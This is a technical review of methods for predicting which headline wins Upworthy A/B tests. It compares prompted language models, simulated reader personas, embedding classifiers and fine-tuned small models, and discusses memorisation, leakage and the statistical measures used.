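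The missed cue also explains little of Opus's error, since its accuracy on the 725 pairs with a question mark was 72.0%, practically the same as on all pairs. Headlines phrased as questions may differ from their rivals in other ways, so the correlations do not show that a question mark drives readers away.

### The Batman headline

One of Jung and An's test pairs shows the pattern in a single story. The winning headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree," had a CTR of 1.20%. The losing headline, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", had a CTR of 0.27%. With the archive's typical 3,100 impressions per headline, that would be about 37 clicks against 8, a difference too large to attribute to luck.

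Opus and the base 8B model both chose the Batman headline, which lost. Two of the features in the table favour the winner, because the Batman headline contains a question mark and only the winner uses the word "I". Length favours the Batman headline by only one word, and neither headline contains a digit. A model that had learned the archive's patterns would therefore have had some basis for choosing the winner, as the fine-tuned 8B model did.

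The features may not be why the headline won, though. It doesn't name the superhero, so a curious reader has to click to find out, while the losing headline gives both the name and the diagnosis. An editor might well have noticed that difference, but the idea that it drew more clicks is a guess about readers' motives, which click counts can't confirm.

The pair is an illustration, not evidence of how often this happens. Jung and An's fixed rule was to pick the shortest pair in which both prompted models were wrong, the fine-tuned model was right and only the loser had a question mark.

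### Could the models have seen the answers?

The Upworthy Research Archive is public and the tests are more than ten years old, so a model's web training data could include the archive's data files or, more simply, pages from Upworthy's website. Upworthy published only the winning headlines there, so a model could pick the winner by choosing the more familiar headline in a pair, without judging the wording.

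Ye and colleagues thought contamination was unlikely. They argued that OpenAI probably hadn't collected these data files, and that the files contain clicks and impressions rather than click-through rates. They also tested whether OpenAI's embeddings could predict which of two headlines had received more impressions, and accuracy was about 50%.

These arguments cover only the data files. A model could still have memorized the winning headlines from the web pages where they were published. The absence of click-through rates also does little to hide the winners. Headlines in the same test received nearly equal numbers of impressions, so the one with the most clicks is almost always the winner. The impressions test examined an embedding model, not GPT-4.

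Jung and An tested whether the base 8B model had memorised headlines. They gave it the first half of each of 600 headlines, the winner and the loser from each of 300 tests, and let it write the rest. It completed one of the 600 exactly. On average it reproduced 4.6% of the remaining words before its first mistake, and it did no better on winners than on losers.

This is good evidence that the base model can't recite the headlines. But recognising a headline is easier than reciting it, and the check can't detect a vague familiarity with the winners. The base model was 53.7% accurate when asked which headline it would click, which suggests that any such familiarity helped it little.

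Neither point can be assumed to hold for Opus or Sonnet, because Jung and An did not run the check on the commercial models. Those models may well have been trained on more of the web, and the prompt gives them a strong hint by naming Upworthy and the years of the tests. Jung and An acknowledge that they did not try a prompt without those details.

Having memorized winners could only have raised the commercial models' scores, so a publisher asking Opus about a new story should expect it to pick the winner at most 72% of the time on pairs like these. Removing Upworthy's name from the prompt and asking Opus to complete half-headlines would be easy ways to check for memorization. A more reliable check would use headline tests that ran after the model's training data ended.

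## Panels of simulated readers

The prompts so far cast the model as a single expert or a single reader, but a real audience is a mixture of groups that may want different headlines. A headline's click-through rate across the whole audience is a weighted average:

CTR = sum over groups of (group's share of the audience) × (CTR within the group)

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) uses the same decomposition for simulated web experiments. An invented example shows why it could matter. Suppose 70% of readers click headline A at a rate of 1.0% and headline B at 1.4%, while the other 30% click A at 2.0% and B at 0.8%. A wins overall, 1.30% to 1.22%, but a model would choose B if it considered only the typical reader. A panel of personas from both groups could correctly choose A.

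The panel could also pick the wrong headline. If the smaller group made up 20% of the audience instead of 30%, B would win by 1.28% to 1.20%. The panel therefore needs roughly the right group shares and a realistic picture of each group, whereas a single prompt needs only a fair guess at the average.

### Ten personas and one generic reader

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026), a September preprint, compares a persona panel with a generic-reader prompt on Upworthy's headlines. The panel has ten fixed personas inspired by survey data on American social media users of the time, including a 38-year-old working mother who checks Facebook in the evening and a 24-year-old man who follows journalists on Twitter. The generic-reader prompt describes only a typical US social-media news reader in 2014.

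Both prompts show the model one headline at a time and ask how likely the reader is to click, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each persona scored each headline three times and the generic reader scored it thirty times, so both averages use thirty scores. Otherwise, a panel could win simply because averaging more scores removes more noise. Maiorano ran the comparison on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

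The headlines came from 190 tests with a clear winner, out of 1,695 in the archive's exploratory release that had enough impressions. To count as a clear winner, a headline had to differ significantly from every rival. Testing more headlines gives more chances for a lucky result, so Maiorano divided the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. Four headlines make six pairs, so each comparison needed p below 0.0083, or z beyond 2.64 rather than 1.96. The Yoko Ono headline would have failed, because its p-value against the runner-up was 0.054.

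Only 11% of the tests passed the threshold, so the scores apply only to unusually clear-cut contests. Even among these, there are more false winners than the threshold implies, because Upworthy's editors sometimes stopped a test based on the results so far.

Maiorano had also examined the outcomes of these tests in earlier work. This matters less than it would for a trained model, because the prompts aren't trained on outcomes. Maiorano also fixed the protocol before collecting the new scores. But the 190 tests can't independently confirm anything the earlier work suggested.

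### The panel did worse

Besides the top-1 hit rate, Maiorano reports two measures that give credit for near misses. Kendall's tau compares the predicted order of all the headlines in a test with the observed order. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Maiorano uses tau-b, which replaces the denominator with √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)), where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the predicted scores and T₂ is the number tied only in CTR.

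Captured lift measures how much of the available gain the chosen headline delivers:

captured lift = (chosen CTR − lowest CTR) / (highest CTR − lowest CTR)

In the fracking test, picking the runner-up would capture (0.72 − 0.56) / (1.24 − 0.56), or 0.24.

| Measure | Gemini, panel | Gemini, generic reader | GPT-4.1, panel | GPT-4.1, generic reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 hit rate | 39.1% | 54.8% | 42.0% | 61.7% |
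| Kendall's tau-b | 0.082 | 0.336 | 0.088 | 0.345 |
| Captured lift | 0.458 | 0.591 | 0.467 | 0.654 |
| Worst headline identified | 43.4% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 52.1% |

Each model has complete scores for 188 of the 190 tests. The generic reader picked the winner 15.7 percentage points more often with Gemini (95% interval, 7.1 to 24.0) and 19.7 points more often with GPT-4.1 (10.6 to 28.7). It also captured more of the lift with both models. The difference is unclear only for identifying the worst headline, where both intervals include zero.

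Averaged over tests, GPT-4.1 put 67% of pairs in the right order with the generic reader and 54% with the panel. These shares equal (1 + τ)/2, because GPT-4.1's scores had no ties. For both models, the interval on the panel's tau includes zero, so the panel's rankings may be no better than random.

Maiorano doesn't report the chance level for these 190 tests. It was 30.4% in a larger set of 399 tests chosen with a looser screen. It is probably higher here, because tests with fewer headlines pass the strict screen more easily, so the panel's 39% to 42% may be only a little above chance.

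Gemini's generic reader did well even though it gave every headline the same average score in 51 of the 188 tests, compared with three for the panel. Kendall's tau is undefined in those tests, and they count toward the top-1 measure only as much as a random guess would. In the other 137 tests, the generic reader must have picked the winner a little over 60% of the time, about the same as GPT-4.1.

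After seeing these results, Maiorano repeated the analysis without tests from the months of faulty randomization. The advantage over the panel in top-1 hit rate shrank to 11.4 points for Gemini (1.7 to 21.0) and grew to 22.4 for GPT-4.1 (12.2 to 32.7). For Gemini, the advantage in tau fell from 0.222 to 0.157, and its interval now includes zero. The panel was still worse at finding winners with both models, but for Gemini the evidence that it was also worse at ranking all the headlines is weak.

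The generic reader also beat the panel in earlier runs with Gemini, scoring 0.393 to the panel's 0.070 on 1,866 tests from the confirmatory release. These scores are Goodman–Kruskal gamma, a measure related to tau that ignores tied pairs. The runs used the looser screen, and the original responses no longer exist, so nobody can check how the software parsed them. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the gap is specific to the 190 selected tests.

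Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers' responses to copy. A poor result for personas doesn't obviously serve that interest.

### Why the panel might have failed

The experiment compares two complete prompts, so it can't show which part of the prompt made the panel do worse. The cause could be the demographic details, the instruction to play a specific person, or the habits Maiorano gave the personas.

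The habits may be the cause, because at least six of the ten descriptions mention some distaste for the style of headline that Upworthy was known for. The 60-year-old man distrusts hyped framing, the 68-year-old retiree avoids headlines that feel like tricks, and the 34-year-old professional is "fatigued by repetitive viral formats". The generic reader has no such dislikes. Real people with these opinions may still click on such headlines, but a model that follows the description closely would rate them lower.

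In the earlier runs, one winning headline that the generic reader ranked first and the panel did not was "Bookmark This For When You're Sad And Instantly Be 100 Times Happier". That fits the explanation, but Maiorano lists only ten such examples from 126 cases, and they don't establish the cause. Rerunning the panel with the dislikes deleted would be an easy test.

The method of combining the personas' answers seems a less likely cause of the panel's lower accuracy. On the set of 399 tests, Maiorano tried six rules, including the median, one that put every persona's scores on the same scale, and two kinds of voting. The median did best, but its top-1 hit rate of 39.3% was still about ten points below the generic reader's 49.2%.

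These results come from one panel. Maiorano never fitted it to Upworthy's actual audience and weighted every persona equally. Better persona descriptions or weights could produce a different result.

The same panel did better than the generic reader at picking Reddit titles. Maiorano compared different titles that users had given to the same image in the same forum. The panel picked the title with the highest share of upvotes in 40.3% of cases and captured 0.452 of the lift, while the generic reader picked it in 30.2% of cases and captured 0.333.

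That is a sizeable advantage across 600 groups of titles, but neither method could rank the titles (gamma was −0.009 for the panel and −0.026 for the generic reader). Ties might explain part of the contradiction. When several titles shared the top score, the software picked whichever came first in the file, so the results of a method that often gives tied scores would depend on the file's order. Upvotes also measure approval among voters, not clicks, and a title's success depends on the time of posting. The Reddit result is a reason not to dismiss personas altogether, but it is weak evidence for using them on headlines.

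### Personas fitted to past winners

Jung and An tried a more elaborate panel whose personas came from click data. They adapted Mixture-of-Personas, a method that Ngoc Bui and colleagues published in 2025, as follows:

1. Sort past headline pairs into eight clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
2. Show Claude Sonnet 5.5 pairs from one cluster, with the winners marked, and ask it to describe the kind of Facebook reader whose clicks produced them. Repeat for each cluster.
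3. Have the model judge each new pair as each of the eight readers, with eight solved pairs from that reader's cluster in the prompt.
4. Combine the eight answers, giving more weight to personas whose cluster resembles the new pair and allowing for how often each persona is wrong.

The weight of persona k is proportional to exp(aₖ + b × sₖ), where sₖ is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the persona's cluster. Jung and An estimated aₖ, b and the personas' error rates from 800 training pairs.

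With Sonnet giving the answers, this panel scored 71.0% on the 600-pair subset (67.5% to 74.7%), about the same as the 70.2% from a single prompt to Opus, a larger model. The personas may not be the reason Sonnet did this well. The panel also had solved examples, and Sonnet with ten similar examples and no personas scored 69.5% on almost exactly the same pairs. The 1.5-point difference is well within the noise on 600 pairs.

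The fitted panel seems to perform much better than Maiorano's, although the comparison is between different measures (pair accuracy and top-1 hit rate) and different models. The fitted panel requires an archive of past tests, and a publisher with such an archive could instead train a simple embedding classifier, which scored about two points higher on the same pairs.

### Agents built from shopping records

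The most favourable results for simulated people come from online shopping, where a company can build each persona from a customer's behaviour. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026) turned anonymized shopping records into 935 personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona and rated two versions of a visual design from 1 to 10. The version with the higher average rating performed better in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions.

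The personas appeared to help a great deal. Without them, the model was right in 9 of the click tests and 13 of the subscription tests. With personas cut down to demographic facts such as age and income, it was right in 13 of the click tests and 6 of the subscription tests. This supports the idea that purchase histories give a model information that demographics don't, and Maiorano's personas were not based on real behaviour.

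The comparison is less fair than Maiorano's because the prompt without a persona produced one answer per test, while the panel averaged 935 answers with the order of the designs shuffled. Some of the improvement may come from asking many times and in both orders.

Accuracy also depended on the question format, falling to 40% on click tests and 45% on subscription tests when the personas rated each design separately. Maiorano's personas rated headlines separately too, so a panel that saw all the headlines together might do better. But the generic reader also rated them separately, so the format alone can't explain why the panel did worse.

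Hut and Masoero simulated 67 comparisons of marketing banners and similar material on a large e-commerce service. They paired each of 1,000 simulated customers with a real customer from the original test, and showed each simulated customer both versions. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time.

They do not consider this clear evidence that the simulation can predict anything. Always picking the new version would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation tended to pick the new version. The tests were also so noisy that, by their estimate, two runs of the same test would agree on which version did better only 69% of the time. The simulation's 70% accuracy has a standard error of six points, so it could easily be a few points too high.

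The 70% to 80% scores from these two studies can't be compared directly with the scores for headlines. The tests compared images and layouts as well as words, and the personas drew on customer records that the Upworthy archive doesn't have for its readers. Benomar and colleagues dropped more than half of their candidate tests because the outcomes were unclear, and they chose the best of four question formats using the same 40 tests on which they report results. Each measure had 20 tests, so the uncertainty is around 20 percentage points either way.

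Even a mediocre prediction can be useful alongside a live test. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) propose lowering the z-score threshold for the predicted winner and raising it for the rival, so that the total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If three quarters of that 5% go to the predicted side, the predicted winner needs a z-score of 1.78 instead of 1.96, and the rival needs 2.24.

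For a two-headline test designed to detect a given difference 80% of the time, this means about 12% fewer readers when the prediction is right and 21% more when it is wrong. The prediction has to be right about 63% of the time to break even. On Maiorano's clear-winner tests, GPT-4.1's generic reader put 67% of pairs in the right order, which is just above that level. Its persona panel got only 54% right, so using it would make the average test longer.

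## Conventional click predictors trained on past tests

Much simpler methods pass that break-even rate on Upworthy's significant pairs, provided they can learn from past tests. A conventional click predictor turns each headline into numbers, subtracts one headline's numbers from the other's, and estimates from past winners how much each difference counts. The last step is usually a logistic regression:

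P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is a difference between the two headlines, and each w is its weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that give past winners the highest probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights so that a few lucky results don't affect them too much.

The Batman pair works as a small example. The weights below are invented, but their signs match the correlations in the archive.

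| Feature | A: "this superhero" | B: "Batman has PTSD" | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| First-person word | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Length in words | 11 | 12 | −1 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

The products add up to 0.97, which gives headline A a 73% chance of winning. Because s is a score for A minus a score for B, the same weights can also rank all the headlines in a test.

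### Visible features

In principle, someone could set the weights from theory instead of past tests. Banerjee and Urminsky (2021), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, collected predictions from psychology about what makes people engage with a message and checked them against thousands of Upworthy's tests. The theories often conflict. For example, simple wording should please readers, but difficult wording can make a message seem important. Similarly, leaving something out should make people curious, but vagueness can make a message less credible.

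The 2021 draft of *The Language That Drives Engagement*, labeled preliminary, found that the textual cues mattered as a group but that earlier research was a poor guide to whether each one helped or hurt. The published abstract is slightly milder, saying that research and industry advice are not always a useful guide to direction. Question marks may be an example. Upworthy's question headlines tended to lose, even though a question points to something the reader doesn't know, which ought to attract clicks. A predictor therefore has to learn from past results whether each cue raises or lowers clicks, as well as by how much.

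Banerjee and Urminsky aimed to test theories rather than pick winners. Jung and An fit a logistic regression to seven visible features but left its score for a supplement. Their correlations allow a rough estimate of accuracy. In the quarter of pairs where one headline has a question mark, the other headline won about 67% of the time. Choosing the headline without a question mark in those pairs and guessing at random in the rest would therefore be right about 54% of the time. Using all seven features would give around 60% if they were unrelated to one another.

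In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde studied text features on a much larger scale, using hundreds of thousands of headline tests from hundreds of news publishers. DeWilde works at Chartbeat, which sells analytics to newsrooms. The researchers' machine-learning model did only modestly better than the baseline, and they concluded that factors other than a headline's content are also important. This result is less encouraging than most from Upworthy, although predicting for hundreds of publishers with one model is harder than predicting for a single site.

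### Word counts and sentence embeddings

A predictor can also use the words themselves. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", scores each word in a headline, giving higher scores to words that few other headlines contain. Jung and An applied it to single words and two-word phrases. A logistic regression on these scores, fitted to their 4,928 training pairs, had a pair accuracy of 69.4% on the 2,892 test pairs (95% interval, 67.7% to 71.1%). On whole tests, its top-1 hit rate was 33.7%, compared with 25.1% by chance.

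Word counts treat "kids" and "children" as unrelated. Embeddings give similar numbers to headlines with similar meanings, so what the predictor learns about one word carries over to its synonyms. When Jung and An replaced the word counts with embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, a small free model, pair accuracy rose 5.3 points (3.3 to 7.3) to 74.7%.

This classifier doesn't need much data. Trained on a random quarter of the training pairs, it still scored 73.6%. Jung and An also trained it on only the 882 pairs from before June 25, 2013, and tested it on pairs from 2015, after Facebook had changed its feed to demote click-bait. It scored 73.1%, compared with 76.3% for the fully trained version on the same pairs. Training on an equally small random sample of recent pairs lowered the score by 1.9 points, so the age of the data explains only about 1.3 points of the loss. About two thirds of Upworthy's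 tests produced a usable pair. At that rate, a publisher would need roughly 1,300 past tests to collect 882 pairs.

The classifier also seems to learn more than a list of visible cues. Jung and An removed every training pair that contained a question mark, then tested the classifier on pairs that had one. Its accuracy was 77.4%, nearly the same as the 77.9% it reached with the full training set.

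Better inputs improved accuracy more than extra tests did. Jung and An fitted a logistic regression to the internal numbers that the base 8B model computes from the text, leaving the model unchanged, and reached 81.3%. Asking the same model directly gave 53.7%, and fitting a regression to its answers to both the reader question and the CTR question raised this only to 56.1%. The model's internal numbers evidently contain much information about clicks that its answers don't reflect.

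### OpenAI's embeddings on whole tests

Ye and colleagues trained models to predict each headline's CTR directly from its embedding, then chose the headline with the highest prediction. They tried several embeddings, each with a linear regression and with a small neural network. They evaluated the models on 3,263 held-out tests, where they put chance accuracy at 33.02%.

| Embedding | Numbers per headline | Top-1, linear regression | Top-1, neural network |
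|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, short | 256 | 46.28% | 44.38% |
| OpenAI, full | 3,072 | 43.06% | 45.17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 42.78% | 36.03% |
| BERT | 768 | 42.32% | 35.89% |
| Word2Vec, short | 256 | 41.07% | 36.96% |
| Word2Vec, long | 3,072 | 40.27% | 37.27% |

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Ye and colleagues averaged the lists for the words in each headline, and even this approach scored slightly higher than GPT-4's best prompted result of 39.96% on the same tests. The OpenAI embeddings for all 77,245 headlines cost 29 cents.

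The best score, 46.28%, is probably a little too high, since it is the highest of twelve on one test set. But predicting raw CTR may have lowered these models' scores. One headline about a cartoon for people who are afraid of gay people got a CTR of 2.89%, more than double that of the winning Yoko Ono headline. A model that predicts raw CTR has to account for such differences between stories, even though they don't help it choose between two headlines for the same story. Subtracting one headline's numbers from the other's removes much of what the two share.

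With linear regression, longer embeddings did no better than the short ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers led the model to fit accidental details of the training data.

Ye and colleagues' evidence against neural networks is weaker, because they tried only one configuration and acknowledge that tuning it might help. In *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026) got 42.79% from a small neural network on 768-number embeddings, nearly seven points more than Ye and colleagues' network got on BERT embeddings of the same length. Sirsat and colleagues describe their 3,263 tests as proprietary, but they are probably the same tests as Ye and colleagues' test set, because the number is the same and the dataset's name contains "lola".

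More training data brought only a small improvement. When Ye and colleagues raised the training share from 20% to 70% of all tests, the hit rate of their best model rose from 44% to 46%. They conclude that a large improvement would take a much bigger dataset, but their results on five other random splits point to a different limit. On those splits, the model picked the winner in 40% to 41% of tests, whether or not it had trained on them. Since it did no better on its own training data, more of the same data is unlikely to help much. Either the model needs better inputs or noise in the tests limits its accuracy.

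### The claim of 87%

The highest accuracy reported for this kind of predictor is 87%, which Will Kurt claimed in 2023 in *Replacing an A/B Test with GPT*, a post on his statistics blog, Count Bayesie. He formed every possible pair of headlines within each Upworthy test, embedded the headlines using OpenAI's GPT-3 family, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and fitted a linear model to the differences. He labeled each training pair with the probability that headline A was truly better than B, given the clicks, rather than with a win or loss. He trained on 104,604 pairs and tested on 10,196.

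Kurt kept only test pairs in which one headline was almost certainly better, and he acknowledges that these are the easiest cases. Selecting pairs this way can raise a predictor's accuracy considerably. Suppose that the gaps in CTR and a predictor's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The predictor would be right on 67% of all pairs, 80% of the third with the widest gaps and 91% of the 5% with the widest gaps.

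Selection can also make a predictor look too cautious. Kurt thought his model was, because predictions it gave about an 80% chance were right closer to 95% of the time. In the invented example, predictions given an 80% chance that are right 80% of the time over all pairs would be right 94% of the time on the widest third. The probabilities from Kurt's model may therefore have been about right for ordinary pairs. He used the model to choose the title of his own post, and it gave the title he picked a 79% chance against "Can GPT make A/B Testing Obsolete?". He took some reassurance from the model's apparent caution, but for a new pair of titles, 79% was probably a better estimate than a higher figure.

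Another concern is leakage, where the training data give away answers to the test. Suppose the test set pairs the Yoko Ono headline with the water-supply headline. If the training data showed that the Yoko Ono headline beat "Un-Fracked" and that "Un-Fracked" beat the water-supply headline, a model could infer the winner without judging the wording.

Kurt guarded against this by removing every title in the test set from the training data. But he doesn't say that he kept whole tests together, and removing titles is not quite enough. If a fourth headline, "What Yoko Ono Knows About Fracking", had also beaten "Un-Fracked", that pair could have stayed in the training data, because neither title appears in the test pair. It would have taught the model that Yoko Ono's name helped with this story. A safer split keeps all the headlines from one test together, in either the training data or the test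 set. Ye and colleagues did this, as did Jung and An.

Leakage may have raised the 87% somewhat, but the selection of pairs probably raised it more. Ye and colleagues' trained models reached 82–84% on significant pairs with a split by test. Kurt's pairs seem more clear-cut, so one would expect accuracy a few points higher even without leakage.

The score of only 74.7% for Jung and An's embedding classifier is harder to explain, since their pairs were also well separated. The difference may come mostly from the embeddings. Kurt and Ye et al. both used OpenAI's embeddings, and the 81.3% from the 8B model's internal numbers shows how much a richer representation can improve accuracy.

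### Hypotheses written by a language model

The numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning, so an editor can't learn much from the weights. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports that Tong Wang and K. Sudhir of the Yale School of Management tried to get readable rules from Upworthy's tests. A language model read small batches of headlines with their results and proposed explanations, for example that concrete details build credibility. The researchers checked each explanation against more of the data and discarded the weak ones.

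They used the surviving rules to train a model that writes headlines, and about 150 people judged the results. Participants chose its headline as the best 44% of the time, while the original headlines and those from a conventionally trained model each got around 30%. ScienceBlog gives no accuracy for picking the winners of past tests. These choices are also stated preferences, which were a poor guide to clicks in the student surveys. The rules could still be used as features in a click predictor, which would make their accuracy easy to measure.

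### The classifier against Claude Opus 5.5

On the same 2,892 pairs, Jung and An's embedding classifier was 74.7% accurate and a single judgement by Opus 5.5 was 72.1% accurate, a difference of 2.6 points (interval 0.5 to 4.7). The classifier was also 3.5 points (1.4 to 5.5) more accurate than Sonnet 5.5 when Sonnet's prompt included ten similar pairs with their winners.

The classifier's lead over Opus is small, and it disappeared when Opus used more computation. On the 600-pair subset, Opus with five votes at high reasoning effort was 0.3 points ahead of the classifier (interval −4.3 to +5.0), so either method could be modestly better.

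The classifier had also learned from thousands of Upworthy's results, while Opus had none in its prompt. A new site has no past tests to train a classifier on, but it can still use Opus. For a publisher with its own archive of tests, the regression on the 8B model's internal numbers looks more promising than either, since it scored nine points higher than a single judgement by Opus on Upworthy's pairs.

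## Language models fine-tuned on past tests

Unlike that regression, fine-tuning changes the 8B model's weights. Jung and An fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, which had picked the winner in 53.7% of significant pairs when they asked which headline it would click. After training, it picked the winner in 83% to 87% of the same pairs, depending on what they trained it to predict.

The wording of the question also mattered much less after training. One version, trained to answer which of two headlines got the higher click rate, scored 85.5% on that question and 85.8% when Jung and An asked which headline it would click.

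They used LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with

W + A × B

where A and B are narrow matrices and only they change during training. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and have 131,072 weights between them. Jung and An trained about 44 million weights this way, spread over all the model's layers. Each training run took between 43 and 79 minutes on a single Apple computer, so a small publisher could afford it.

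### Four training targets

The four versions learned from the same archive of past tests but had different targets.

In **CTR regression**, the prompt contains one headline, and the model predicts the log-odds of a click. Jung and An adapted this method from Ye and colleagues, who predicted the raw click-through rate (CTR). They subtracted the story's average from each headline's target to remove the effect of the story's own appeal.

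In pair classification, the prompt contains two headlines from one test, and the model answers A or B. The training examples were about 17,000 significant pairs, each presented in both orders.

In **share matching**, the prompt lists up to eight headlines from one test, each labelled with a letter. Training moves the model's probability for each letter towards that headline's share of the test's summed click rates. In the fracking test, the shares are 22% for the water-supply headline, 29% for "Un-Fracked" and 49% for the Yoko Ono headline. Joseph Suh and colleagues developed the method for survey answers.

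A language model can be fine-tuned on the number of clicks and impressions that each headline received. Each prompt contains one headline and the question of whether the reader would click or skip it.

| Training target | Headlines per prompt | Pair accuracy (chance 50%) | Top-1 hit rate (chance 25.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR regression | 1 | 82.7% (81.4–84.1) | 43.4% |
| Pair classification | 2 | 85.5% (84.2–86.8) | 45.4% |
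| Share matching | up to 8 | 86.5% (85.3–87.8) | 46.1% |
| Click counts | 1 | 87.4% (86.2–88.6) | 47.0% |

All four are well ahead of the embedding classifier's 74.7% on the same pairs. About half of that lead seems to come from a larger model's representation of the text, because a regression on the 8B model without fine-tuning already reached 81.3%. Fine-tuning added between one and six points.

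CTR regression probably scores lowest because its target depends on headlines that aren't in the prompt. "Un-Fracked" had a CTR of 0.72%, slightly below the average for its test on the log scale, but it would have been above average if the editors had tested it only against the water-supply headline. The regression would predict the same number in both cases, whereas the other three targets depend only on how headlines in the same test compare. Jung and An don't test this explanation, and the regression also differs from the other three methods in its prompt and output layer.

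### A separate term for the story

The click-count target deals with the story's appeal explicitly. For headline j in test i, the predicted click rate is

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + s)))

where s is the model's score for the headline and α is a number shared by all the headlines in the test. Given n impressions and c clicks for each headline, training looks for the scores that maximize the binomial log-likelihood

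sum over headlines of [ c × log r + (n − c) × log(1 − r) ]

Up to a constant, this is the log-probability of the observed clicks if each impression independently had probability r of getting a click.

Suppose the model gives the three fracking headlines scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The best-fitting α, about −5.1, makes the predicted clicks add up to the test's total of 68. The predictions are then 16, 19 and 33 clicks, close to the actual 15, 19 and 34. If the story had been twice as popular, with 30, 38 and 68 clicks, α would have risen by about 0.7 and the same scores would have fitted just as well, so a story's popularity doesn't raise its headlines' scores.

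Jung and An recalculate the best α for each of the 7,537 headline sets in the training data whenever they update the model, rather than storing the values. This leads to the same updates as learning α and the scores together.

*PushGen* (2025), a paper on writing notifications for short videos, reports the same problem. Its developers found it unsuitable to predict each notification's CTR on its own, because clicks also depended on the video's topic, its quality and the popularity of its author. They instead trained on comparisons between notifications for the same video.

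It is unknown how much the story term adds to accuracy. Jung and An also trained a version with a single α for all tests, and its accuracy was 34 points lower. But that run never reached a good fit, so the drop reflects both the missing story term and the failed training.

### Why counts and shares give nearly the same model

Click counts and share matching look like different targets, but at low click rates they are almost the same. The argument has four steps:

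1. When r is around 1%, it is nearly equal to e^(α + s), and log(1 − r) is nearly equal to −r.
2. The log-likelihood for one test is then roughly the sum of c × (α + s) − n × e^(α + s) over its headlines.
3. The best α makes the predicted clicks add up to the test's actual total, C. This means that e^α = C / (sum of n × e^s).
4. Putting that value back in leaves the sum of c × log p, plus a constant, where p = n × e^s / (sum of n × e^s) is a headline's predicted share of the clicks.

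The last expression is highest when the predicted shares match the observed ones. Apart from another constant, it equals −C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones. Share matching minimizes the same divergence without the factor C. It uses shares of click rates, while the count target uses shares of clicks, but the two are nearly equal because Upworthy gave the headlines in a test similar numbers of impressions. With scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, the predicted shares in the fracking test are about 23%, 28% and 48%.

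The approximation should be good for Upworthy, where the median click rate in the training data was 1.0% and 95% of rates were below 3.1%.

Because of the factor C, the count target gives more weight to tests with more clicks. Another Upworthy test, with two headlines about attitudes to gay people, drew 161 clicks, so it counts about 2.4 times as much as the fracking test under the count target. The two tests count equally under share matching. The count model also scores each headline alone, while the share model's prompt includes the competing headlines.

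Jung and An preregistered a comparison of the count model with share matching. The count model was 0.9 points more accurate, but the interval for the difference was −0.2 to +2.0, so it didn't meet their criterion for beating share matching. When they retrained both with two more random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training data, the average difference fell to 0.4 points.

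They also compared the models on all 38,931 pairs of headlines from the test experiments, including near-ties. The count model led by 0.85 points (interval 0.42 to 1.28). They wrote the rule for this comparison after seeing the main result, so they treat this lead as a hypothesis for a new study. Even if the difference is real, it is too small to matter much to a publisher.

Showing the model the rival headlines seems to add little to its accuracy. An editor with 25 drafts could therefore have it score each one separately and sort them by score, instead of comparing every pair in both orders.

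Training on the size of each win seems to help. When Jung and An trained the one-headline model only on which headline in each pair had won, its accuracy fell by 1.9 points (0.9 to 3.0). A narrow win may be luck, and training only on winners gives it the same weight as a large one.

### Small models do nearly as well

Fine-tuning on click counts also worked on much smaller models.

| Base model | Parameters | Pair accuracy (chance 50%) |
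|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 84.9% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 88.4% |

The smallest model beat every prompted model that Jung and An tried. On all 2,892 pairs, it was 11.1 points (9.2 to 13.1) more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 when Opus judged each pair once. On the 600-pair subset, it was 7.3 points (3.2 to 11.5) more accurate than Opus with high reasoning effort and five votes. It also beat Opus's single judgements in every month of the test period. Two more training runs with different seeds scored 82.7% and 82.5%.

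The small model learned from thousands of Upworthy's test results, and nobody has fine-tuned Opus on the same data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the small model would predict better than Opus if both had the same training.

Among fine-tuned models, the benefit of size seems to level off. Going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the count model's accuracy by 0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero, though it raised the pair classifier's by 1.5 points (0.2 to 2.7). Differences between model families are also small. At 8 billion parameters, Llama's one-point lead over Qwen is just within the margin of error.

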